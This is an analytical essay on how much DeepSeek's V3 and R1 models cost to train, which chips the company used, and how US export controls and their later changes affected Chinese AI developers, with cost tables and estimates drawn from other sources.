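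Besides research, staff and chips, DeepSeek's sum leaves out ablation experiments, in which engineers remove or change one component of a model to see how much it contributes. During the last stage of training, V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model that DeepSeek already had in-house. The 5,000 hours listed for that stage almost certainly do not cover the training of that model, since R1's own training later turned out to need far more.

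### What R1 added to the bill

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's own training cost in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a quarter as many as for V3. Training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1. Generating the examples for fine-tuning used another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

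More than two-thirds of that money went on R1-Zero, which DeepSeek never offered as a product. It belongs in the sum because R1 learned from solutions that R1-Zero generated. The sum leaves out earlier trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips, the six distilled models and, most importantly, the pretraining of V3-Base. Adding V3-Base brings the cost of training R1 to about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning stage accounts for 5%.

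CTV News described the $294,000 as much lower than the figures reported for American rivals, but that compares the last 5% of R1's training cost with the full training cost of other models. Scientific American explained that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

The disclosure also bears on an earlier suspicion. The original R1 paper did not state how much computing the model took, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, thought DeepSeek had left this out deliberately because the true amount would reveal more GPUs than its public story suggested. By DeepSeek's later account, the training needed only 512 chips. That account is also self-reported, but engineers can test it. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems in 101,000 GPU-hours, or 68 seconds of one chip's time per attempt, including writing the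 answer, scoring it and updating the model. DeepSeek has published the weights, so anyone with similar chips can measure how fast the model writes and judge whether 68 seconds is enough.

### What DeepSeek spent as a company

Patel and colleagues wrote that quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 was like quoting one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, shared access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The table compares their estimates with DeepSeek's figures.

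| What the figure counts | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R1's training on top of V3-Base | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| V3-Base and R1 together | $5.9 million | Sum of DeepSeek's figures |
| Buying the 2,048 chips that trained V3 | About $41 million | The $20,000 a chip implied by Amodei's figures |
| GPUs bought over the company's history | More than $500 million | Patel and colleagues |
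| All 50,000 chips | About $1 billion | Amodei, from press reports |
| Servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
| Operating the servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |

DeepSeek has not published its total spending, and the larger estimates are uncertain. Deccan Herald and many other accounts gave SemiAnalysis's estimate for servers as $1.3 billion, but the SemiAnalysis page now gives $1.6 billion. The estimates also depend on how many chips DeepSeek has, which remains in dispute. But even the lowest chip estimate is about 90 times the cost of V3's final training run.

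These amounts measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The $5.6 million is roughly what a competent team would spend to repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's recipe and data. The much larger amounts are what it cost to run an organisation able to find that recipe. Patel and colleagues give the example of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for shrinking the key-value cache, which took a team several months and a great deal of computing to develop. V3's $5.6 million includes none of that development cost.

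Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), using figures they disclosed as they prepared to go public. At both companies, and at a third, much larger one, the final runs took less than half of R&D computing spending. If DeepSeek was similar, the computing behind V3 cost at least $11 million, and probably much more. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argued at the time that the price of the final run should not be used to estimate what frontier models cost.

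Comparing the costs of final training runs is fairer than comparing one run with a company's whole budget, but the result still depends on how those costs are calculated. Taboga cites estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By those estimates, V3 cost one-thirtieth as much as Llama, but it used one-eleventh as many GPU-hours. Llama's 30.8 million GPU-hours would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, so different hourly prices account for a factor of nearly three in the apparent cost gap.

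### Amodei's calculation

Amodei argued that V3 was an expected step because training costs were already falling fast. In 2020 he and his colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 1.68 a year, and in January 2025 he guessed that the factor was about 4. He attributed such gains to a steady accumulation of improvements, which often reduce computing by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. Four improvements by a factor of 1.2 and one by a factor of 2, all in the same year, multiply to a factor of about 4.

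He applied this rate to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which he treated as about a year old. A year of progress should make a model of equal quality about 4 times cheaper. But he thought V3 was worse than the American models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that the American companies could have matched V3 with half of what they had spent. Multiplying the two factors gives 8, so V3 would be on trend if it cost one-eighth as much as they did. In general terms:

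$$\text{expected cost of V3} = \frac{C}{g^{\,t} \times q}$$

Here *C* is the cost of the American model, *g* is the factor by which costs fall each year, *t* is the time between the two models in years, and *q* is the allowance for V3's lower quality. With *g* = 4, *t* = 1 and *q* = 2, a cost of $5.6 million is on trend if the American model cost about $45 million.

Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", but he wrote only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $30 million, the formula predicts $3.75 million for V3, and DeepSeek spent about 50% more than that. If Sonnet cost $60 million, the formula predicts $7.5 million, and DeepSeek spent about 25% less. Outsiders cannot check his conclusion because, unlike Amodei, they do not know the exact figure.

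The result also depends on the other inputs. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, and he described the American models as 7 to 10 months older. Using that gap instead of a full year lowers the expected saving. For several rates of progress, the table shows how much the American model must have cost for V3 to be on trend. If it cost more than that, V3 was ahead of the trend.

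| Yearly fall in cost | Gap of one year | Gap of 7 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (Amodei's team, 2020) | $19 million | $15–17 million |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess for 2025) | $45 million | $25–35 million |
| 10 times | $112 million | $43–76 million |

If training costs fell fourfold a year, Amodei's dates and his figure of "a few $10M's" put V3 close to the trend, perhaps a little ahead of it. At the 2020 rate, V3 would be clearly ahead. But Amodei was probably right that the rate had risen since then, and the 2020 rate did not count better engineering or better chips.

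The allowance for quality matters just as much. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in the *Nature* supplement, V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 points on a broad exam of general knowledge and by 3.3 on a reading test, but trailed it by 2.7 points on programming problems and by 5.9 on graduate-level science. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests, on which he said Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, and he thought a factor of 2 was generous to V3. Converting such scores into a single factor requires knowing how each score rises with spending. If the two models were equal, *q* would be 1, and with a gap of a year V3 would be ahead of the trend as long as Sonnet cost more than $22 million.

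### How fast costs were falling

A good independent measure of algorithmic progress would settle part of this, but Amodei calls his fourfold rate a guess. Patel and colleagues also give a factor of 4 a year, without naming the researchers who estimated it. They add that Amodei argued for faster progress, up to a factor of 10, but that does not match his essay, where he uses 10 for the size of a rare single improvement and for the fall in price between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 15 months.

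That fall in price is more public evidence, and it works out at a factor of about 6 a year. Patel and colleagues report that the price of running a model of GPT-3's quality had fallen by a factor of 1,200. They expected costs at V3's level to fall by up to another factor of 5 before the end of 2025, so they saw V3 as part of a continuing steep decline. But prices also reflect better chips and thinner profit margins. They thought DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win customers, and that Google probably wasn't, although its Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was even cheaper. Google had released that reasoning model a month before R1, and it scored higher on the three tests for which Google gave results. Three tests chosen by the seller are weak evidence of quality, but the model's price shows that R1 was not the only cheap reasoning model on the market.

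Depending on which plausible rate is used, V3 could have been anywhere from somewhat behind the trend to about twice as good as the trend predicted. It is hard to find assumptions that make V3 ten times better than expected from a leading American company, which is the conclusion many readers drew from the $6 million figure.

### A much bigger surprise for anyone watching open models

The same formula gives a different answer if V3 is compared with Llama 3.1 405B instead of Sonnet. Meta released that model in July 2024, five months before V3. At a fourfold yearly rate, costs should fall by a factor of about 1.8 in five months. V3 used 11 times fewer GPU-hours than Llama and, in Willison's view, looked like the stronger model. By that comparison, DeepSeek was at least six times ahead of the trend.

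Much of the disagreement about V3's cost comes from this difference in reference points. Researchers outside the large companies knew the state of the art mainly through published models. The best of those came from Meta, which had trained a model that used every parameter for every token instead of a mixture of experts, a design that had been public for years. DeepSeek used that design very well, and V3's smaller number of active parameters is enough to account for nearly the whole gap in GPU-hours between the two models.

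Closed companies may have moved in the same direction earlier without saying so. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they were the first to show that training with 8-bit numbers works on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues say leading American laboratories had been doing it for some time. If so, DeepSeek was the first to publish the result, which is valuable but does not advance the state of the art. Multi-head latent attention seems to have been new to everyone. Patel and colleagues say it cut the stored data needed for each query by about 93% and caught the attention of many leading American laboratories, though DeepSeek had introduced it with V2 in May 2024.

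So V3 could be both a large jump for open models and an ordinary step for the industry. Someone who learned of DeepSeek in January 2025 and could compare it only with Llama was right to be astonished. Amodei had much less reason to be, because he could see Anthropic's internal costs.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

These comparisons provide little evidence of what it costs to build a model better than any existing one, because DeepSeek was catching up, and a company in that position has several advantages over the one it follows.

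Falling training costs help followers most. Suppose a leader spends $100 million to reach some level of ability, and costs fall by a factor of 4 a year. A follower that reaches the same level a year later spends $25 million, and one that waits two years spends about $6 million. The leader doesn't get this saving because it gets there first. A follower also knows that its target is possible. OpenAI had to find out whether reinforcement learning would turn a language model into a good reasoner, and presumably paid for experiments that failed. DeepSeek knew from o1 that some version of the idea worked. A follower can also learn from published research and possibly from the leader's outputs, which is the subject of the dispute over distillation.

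Epoch AI looked for signs of this advantage in how companies spend their computing budgets. A company that learns from the frontier should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take a larger share of the budget. MiniMax's share was higher than that of the larger company in the comparison, but Zhipu's was not. Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies. Followers also have other reasons to experiment. According to another Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies that are so short of computing have to search for ways to use it more efficiently, and that search may use up the computing they save on exploration.

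Patel and colleagues agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek had caught up with o1 so quickly because the reasoning stage was still cheap. They expected followers to take longer to match a leader's release as companies learned to spend more on this stage. The four-month gap after o1 was therefore a poor guide to later gaps, whichever company was leading.

### Whether R1 was evidence of faster progress

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a break in the trend. It borrows a theory from evolutionary biology in which long quiet periods alternate with sudden change, and counts DeepSeek's release among the sudden changes because it "invalidated prevailing cost assumptions overnight". The paper proposes detecting such events by measuring how quickly users move from one set of models to another, but it leaves the measurement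 to future work and so does not establish that January 2025 passes the test. The release certainly changed investors' assumptions, but that could have happened even if the cost of training had been falling at the same speed all along.

Baciak and colleagues also cite better evidence of acceleration, but that acceleration began before R1. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale and tracks the best model at each moment. Its analysts found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came nine months before R1 and five months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. In Epoch AI's later data, which run to September 2026, the pace since September 2024 was about 14 points a year. If R1 had sped up the frontier, the rate should have risen after January 2025, but it stayed about the same.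 R1's open recipe may still have helped keep the pace from slowing, but the index can't measure that.

Another reason R1 was weak evidence of faster progress at the frontier is that o1 came first, and OpenAI had already announced o3. It is also unclear whether R1's reasoning stage was unusually cheap, because OpenAI has never published what o1 cost and there were no earlier known costs to establish a trend. V3 can be compared with a trend, and the available figures put it within a factor of about two, in either direction, of the trend for leading American companies. The most reasonable conclusion is that the two models were ordinary progress by a new entrant, though of unusually high quality and published in unusual detail, and that they were better evidence of how many companies could keep up than of how fast the leaders were moving.

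The GPU-hours behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, counted the same way as DeepSeek's, would do the most to reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish them now at little commercial risk, since all three models are long out of date. If Sonnet took as many hours as Llama, 30.8 million, it would have cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, and V3 would have been ahead of Amodei's own trend. If Sonnet took 10 million, V3 was well behind the trend.

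DeepSeek could also disclose how much computing it used for experiments before the final run, which would show whether its methods were cheap to develop or only to reproduce. An independent team could test the cost of reproducing them by training a model of V3's size from the published recipe. But DeepSeek has not released the training data, so if the new model fell short of V3, it would be unclear whether the cause was different data or spending that DeepSeek had not counted.

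## Which chips DeepSeek had and what the controls did afterwards

DeepSeek published how many hours its chips had run, but the argument over export controls also depends on which chips they were and how the company got them. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, the chip DeepSeek reported using. US rules had barred exports of the H100 to China since before it went on sale. Since R1, the US government has loosened and tightened its rules several times and DeepSeek has released a new generation of models, so there is now some evidence for checking the predictions made in January 2025.

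### DeepSeek's chips in January 2025

The table grades the main claims by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s trained V3, and 512 trained R1 | DeepSeek | Disclosed |
| High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 | *Financial Times* | Estimated, with several sources in agreement |
| High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s | SemiAnalysis, from unnamed industry sources | Estimated |
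| DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s | Some Chinese news media | Alleged |
| Smugglers supplied some of DeepSeek's chips | Amodei, who thought it probable | Alleged |
| DeepSeek's computing fully complied with the rules | Nvidia | Asserted without published evidence |

Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site, found that few developers disclose even as much about their hardware as DeepSeek did. CSIS points out that DeepSeek also had a reason to lie, because admitting that it had H100s would have meant confessing to a breach of US law.

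DeepSeek's account of V3 has some outside support. The first came from Thompson, who observed that DeepSeek's methods suit chips with a slow interconnect. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to work out from a model's weights what kind of chip generated its starting values. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values in V3, and Nvidia's newer B300 could not, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). But the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) explains. The test therefore indicates that V3 used the generation of chips DeepSeek claimed, but not whether those chips were legal.

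SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips is consistent with DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 for training V3, which would have needed only a fifth of the estimated H800s. The 50,000 chips also provide less computing power than the total suggests, because most are H20s. At RAND's ratio of 6.7 H20s to one H100, the 30,000 H20s match about 4,500 H100s. If each H800 counts as one H100, the whole stock equals roughly 24,500 H100s, and the 10,000 actual H100s make up two-fifths of that. They are also the only chips in the estimate that the rules had always barred. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek had a large illegal stock but did not need it to train V3.

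Nvidia said on the day its shares crashed that DeepSeek's computing complied with export controls. Nvidia knows what it sold to its own customers but cannot vouch for every reseller, and it had an obvious interest in saying that DeepSeek had complied.

Chips were being smuggled into China by then, though none of the evidence described here identifies DeepSeek as a buyer. Industry sources told CSIS that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When inspectors gave notice of a visit, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. In one fiscal year, 18% of Nvidia's revenue was billed to Singapore, but only 2% came from products shipped there. That gap proves little by itself, because a company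 can lawfully pay in one country and take delivery in another. Singaporean police later arrested three people accused of helping chips reach China.

### Why the H800 was legal

The October 2022 rule barred a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, so the H800's slower interconnect made it legal.

The October 2023 revision replaced the interconnect speed test with one for performance density (processing power relative to chip size), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also required companies to notify the government before selling some chips that fell just under the new limits. Nvidia now had to cut processing power itself, which is why the H20 was so much weaker.

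Lin and Heim argued, including in The Wire China, that an earlier ban on the H800 would have left DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s. Their argument leaves out the A100s that High-Flyer had bought before any controls existed. An A100 trains at a third to a sixth of an H800's speed, depending on whether the program uses 8-bit numbers, so in theory 6,500 to 13,000 of them could have trained V3 in the same two months. An earlier ban would have made V3 slower and more awkward to build, and would have tied up chips that DeepSeek wanted for experiments, but it probably would not have stopped a company that already owned so much hardware.

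### Liang on chips and money

Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and that the company had no plans to raise funds in the short term. He said this six months before R1, so he was not excusing a disappointment or making a success look more impressive. DeepSeek's later conduct is consistent with his remark. The company restricted new registrations in early 2025, and in November 2026 it limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free up computing for training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times.

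Money later became a problem for DeepSeek, partly because of chips. A company that cannot freely buy the best chips has to pay for many more of the weaker ones, along with the buildings, power and engineers to run them. In July 2026 DeepSeek raised funds from institutional investors for the first time, and Liang told them that training on Chinese chips was a priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, at a cost of about $2.6 billion, as recounted in *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

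### R2 and the return of Nvidia's chips

People expected DeepSeek to release R2 in the spring of 2025. In August the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, the training runs kept failing even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The delay may also have had other causes, such as disappointing results. If the story is accurate, it is the clearest case of a chip shortage holding DeepSeek back, though pressure from Beijing to use Huawei's chips caused part of the delay.

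The US government began requiring licences to export the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them in return for a share of the revenue. In December it said it would allow the H200 too. According to Financial Express, Nvidia may now ship both chips to China, and the US government takes 25% of the sales. The H200 has the H100's processing power and a fast interconnect, so it is a better training chip than the H800, which the US barred in 2023 because of its performance.

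The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted H200 sales to China would shrink the American advantage in computing to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The estimate depends on how many chips Chinese companies want and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. IFP also warned that, if supply was short, making H200s for China would use memory and packaging capacity that Nvidia needed for newer chips sold to the United States and its allies.

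These reversals spoil the test of strict controls that both supporters and critics had hoped for. Neither side can fairly credit or blame strict controls for what happened while the government was licensing sales.

### V4 and the traces of Blackwell

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, the smaller Flash and the larger Pro. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reported that DeepSeek had let Chinese chipmakers test the model before release but had refused Nvidia and AMD the same access. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips in some of the training, which many readers took to mean that Huawei had replaced Nvidia.

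Ascend chips are much better at some parts of training than others, though. James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had handled post-training for V4-Pro. Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it consists largely of generating answers and scoring them, which is close to ordinary inference. The claim is about a team led by Huawei, so it does not show how DeepSeek trained the version it released.

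In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) examined a leaked transcript of a talk in which Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. They calculated that these chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but found no proof that DeepSeek had pretrained V4 on them.

A senior Trump administration official had already given Reuters a different account in February. He said DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. He also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. He offered no public evidence.

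DePue's group, UnemploymentLabs, published some in November. Its method relies on a step at the start of training, when software fills the new model's parameters with random-looking numbers. On Nvidia chips these numbers usually come from an algorithm called Philox, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The chip divides the work among its processor cores, so the number of cores determines where each value lands. Chips of the H100's generation have 132 active cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

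Training then overwrites nearly all of these values. A few survive, such as those belonging to tokens that never appeared in the training text. DePue told reporters that the group had searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce the survivors, according to Soha (2026), a Vietnamese news site. The group then checked two of the matches on real chips:

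- **DeepSeek-V4-Flash.** A B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of values that the group had selected, 445 of them exact in every bit. Training had partly altered the other eight. An H100 reproduced none of the corresponding values.
- **Kimi K3.** A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows.

The group also found Blackwell layouts in V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and a model from Ant Group. It tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosed hardware every time. That is strong evidence that the technique works, and an exact match across hundreds of rows is very unlikely to be chance.

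The traces are weaker evidence about the rest of the training, because a developer could generate the starting values on one machine and train on another. *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the group as saying that the traces support "without proving" the inference that Blackwell did the training. Still, engineers have little reason to start a model on scarce chips and then move it to worse ones. The group identified one other possible source of the traces, AMD chips in an unusual configuration, which it ruled out for V4-Flash and thought very unlikely for the others. China cannot freely import those AMD chips either, so this explanation would not clear the companies.

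Outsiders have only partly checked the results. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed them, but he did not name the researchers, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls. By 14 November the public code covered five sets of weights, but not V4-Pro's, and nobody outside the group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The weights cannot show where the chips were or who owned them. The American official said they were in Inner Mongolia but would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips in China, which would mean that Washington had failed to enforce its rules, or rented chips in a data centre abroad, which would mean that the rules had left a gap. According to an industry survey that Huxiu cites but does not identify, Moonshot did about 70% of Kimi's frontier pretraining on Blackwells rented abroad and most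 of the rest on Nvidia chips in China. The newest models that DePue's group examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi still carry traces of the older generation of chips, so access to Blackwell was far from universal.

The group estimated that the final training runs of five models took about 12,000 Blackwells in total, including 3,000 for V4-Pro and 4,500 for K3, though it was not confident in these figures because they depend on guesses about training time and data. The total is consistent with Amodei's defence of the controls in January 2025, when he said they were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. But K3 came close to the best American models. If 4,500 chips were enough for its final run, controls that stop only shipments in the hundreds of thousands can leave China near the frontier, though they would limit how many people it can serve and how many experiments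 it can run.

### The rule on rented chips

People following the subject knew about the gap before R1. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the AI Diffusion Framework came out in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described Chinese companies renting from American cloud providers and from data centres abroad. Malaysia alone had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta's data centres used worldwide at the start of 2024.

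The Diffusion Framework would have made this harder, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and announced in May 2025 that it would not. The department instead issued guidance that training AI for Chinese companies could be a warning sign of military use and that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

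A new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect on 19 November 2026, after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to reach China. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count together towards this threshold. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

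The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. If an H800 counts the same as an H100, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have been 2.7 times the threshold, and the 512 used for R1's reasoning stage would have been about a third below it. A Chinese laboratory with a good pretrained model could still rent enough computing abroad, without this licence, to repeat what DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1. It could not repeat what American companies now do at that stage, because they have raised their spending on it so much.

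Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether renting was ever legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier BIS advice that selling computing as a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule, which covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" in China, had forbidden the practice all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If renting was legal, Chinese companies trained on Blackwells because the US government let them; otherwise, the government overlooked a large and public trade for three years.

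In the first reports of the rule's effects, bankers had begun to reconsider loans for a cluster that a Singapore company was building for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule, together with American measures against distillation, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, but he also called it "a huge boost" for the switch to Chinese chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

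### How far behind Chinese models are

Three institutions have measured the gap between Chinese and American models, or something close to it:

| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Time until a Chinese model matched the best American score on its Capabilities Index | Seven months on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, September 2025 | DeepSeek's models against four American ones on 19 tests | The best American model led on almost every test, and solved over 20% more tasks in software and cybersecurity |
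| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open models against closed ones, whatever their country | About four to eight months |

Epoch AI's figure is the most useful for judging the controls because it covers several years and measures the lag in time directly. But a lag in months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a Chinese company seven months behind is about eight points behind on the index. If the frontier moved almost twice as fast, the same eight points would be a lag of only four months. The American centre tested particular models on particular days, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The British institute compared open models with closed ones, which is a rough guide to the same gap because most of the best open models are Chinese.

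All three measure published models on tests, so they cannot show how widely each country can use its models, which is where Ball and Allen expected the controls to have most effect. Other evidence favours Ball and Allen on that point. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions after K3 came out, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Wall Street Journal* that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in the same story.

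### What each camp can fairly claim

Supporters of the controls can say that, four years after the first rules, Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips badly enough to seek them abroad. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek's own engineers complain of shortages. But the average measured lead is only about half the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic set as a goal.

Critics can point out that the gap remained a matter of months through every tightening of the rules. They also now have better evidence that scarcity redirected research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, China's research shifted, relative to other work, towards saving computing, for example by compressing models and making inference more efficient. Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers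 copied open language-model repositories to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per repository for Chinese-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones.

Jin and colleagues report an association but do not show that the controls caused it. The extra copying amounts to about one copy per repository every seven or eight weeks, and DeepSeek's success may explain some of the interest in open models. The research trend supports the modest claim that the controls steered Chinese engineers towards efficiency. Neither measure shows whether those engineers achieved more in total than they would have with plenty of chips.

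One part of Huang's prediction, that Chinese developers would build on other companies' hardware, has held up better than his critics expected. DeepSeek has rewritten several of its core software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips and published them, which makes it easier for other developers to leave Nvidia. But DeepSeek also appears to have started V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it still depended on Nvidia while it prepared to switch.

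Nobody can compare these results with a China that had free access to chips, and the Blackwell traces add a further difficulty. Chinese companies also still got advanced chips by stockpiling, renting, smuggling and sometimes legally buying them. Isolating the effect of the controls would require a group of similar companies that the rules did not touch, and none exists. American laboratories have more money and different customers, and European ones had far less state support and fewer engineers. If BIS enforces the November rule, supporters of the controls will have fewer loopholes to blame for any failures.

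### What V5 could change

STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 3 November, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expected the training to take place in 2027. Later in November, people familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that DeepSeek was already training V5 on Ascend chips. The accounts may differ because they refer to different stages, and DeepSeek has confirmed none of them.

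Pretraining on Chinese chips would be unusual but not unprecedented. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference and rarely for pretraining large models. One apparent exception is the food-delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a model called LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated its training computation by multiplying six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens:

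$$6 \times 48\text{ billion} \times 35\text{ trillion} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}$$

The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V3, the run that alarmed Washington. Meituan's run, if it happened as described, was three times as large. Its account was judged technically plausible but could not be verified, and LongCat-2.0 performs well below the leading models.

They also estimated that one GB300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, does the inference work of roughly three Ascend 950DTs and the training work of eight to ten. The gap is wider in training because training depends more on raw arithmetic and on constant exchanges between chips. By their model, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model of K3's size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, and 50,000 GB300s could do it in five. On the same assumptions, 16,000 Ascends would need about five months for K3 and three weeks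 for V3. So even a modest Ascend cluster could now repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training of V3, but matching the models of 2027 would be much harder.

The main technical doubt is whether thousands of Ascends can work together for that long. Huxiu reports that when DeepSeek spread a mixture of experts over 128 chips instead of eight, the speed of collecting the experts' results fell by about 20%. Larger clusters also break down more often. Huawei says a cluster of 1,000 chips runs for 300 hours on average between failures, and if failures rise in proportion to size, a cluster of 16,000 would fail about every 19 hours. Nvidia's clusters also break down, but their users have years of experience restarting them quickly. Huxiu expects no results from the Ascend plan before 2027 and thinks the full effect will take until 2028, when Huawei has delivered all the chips.

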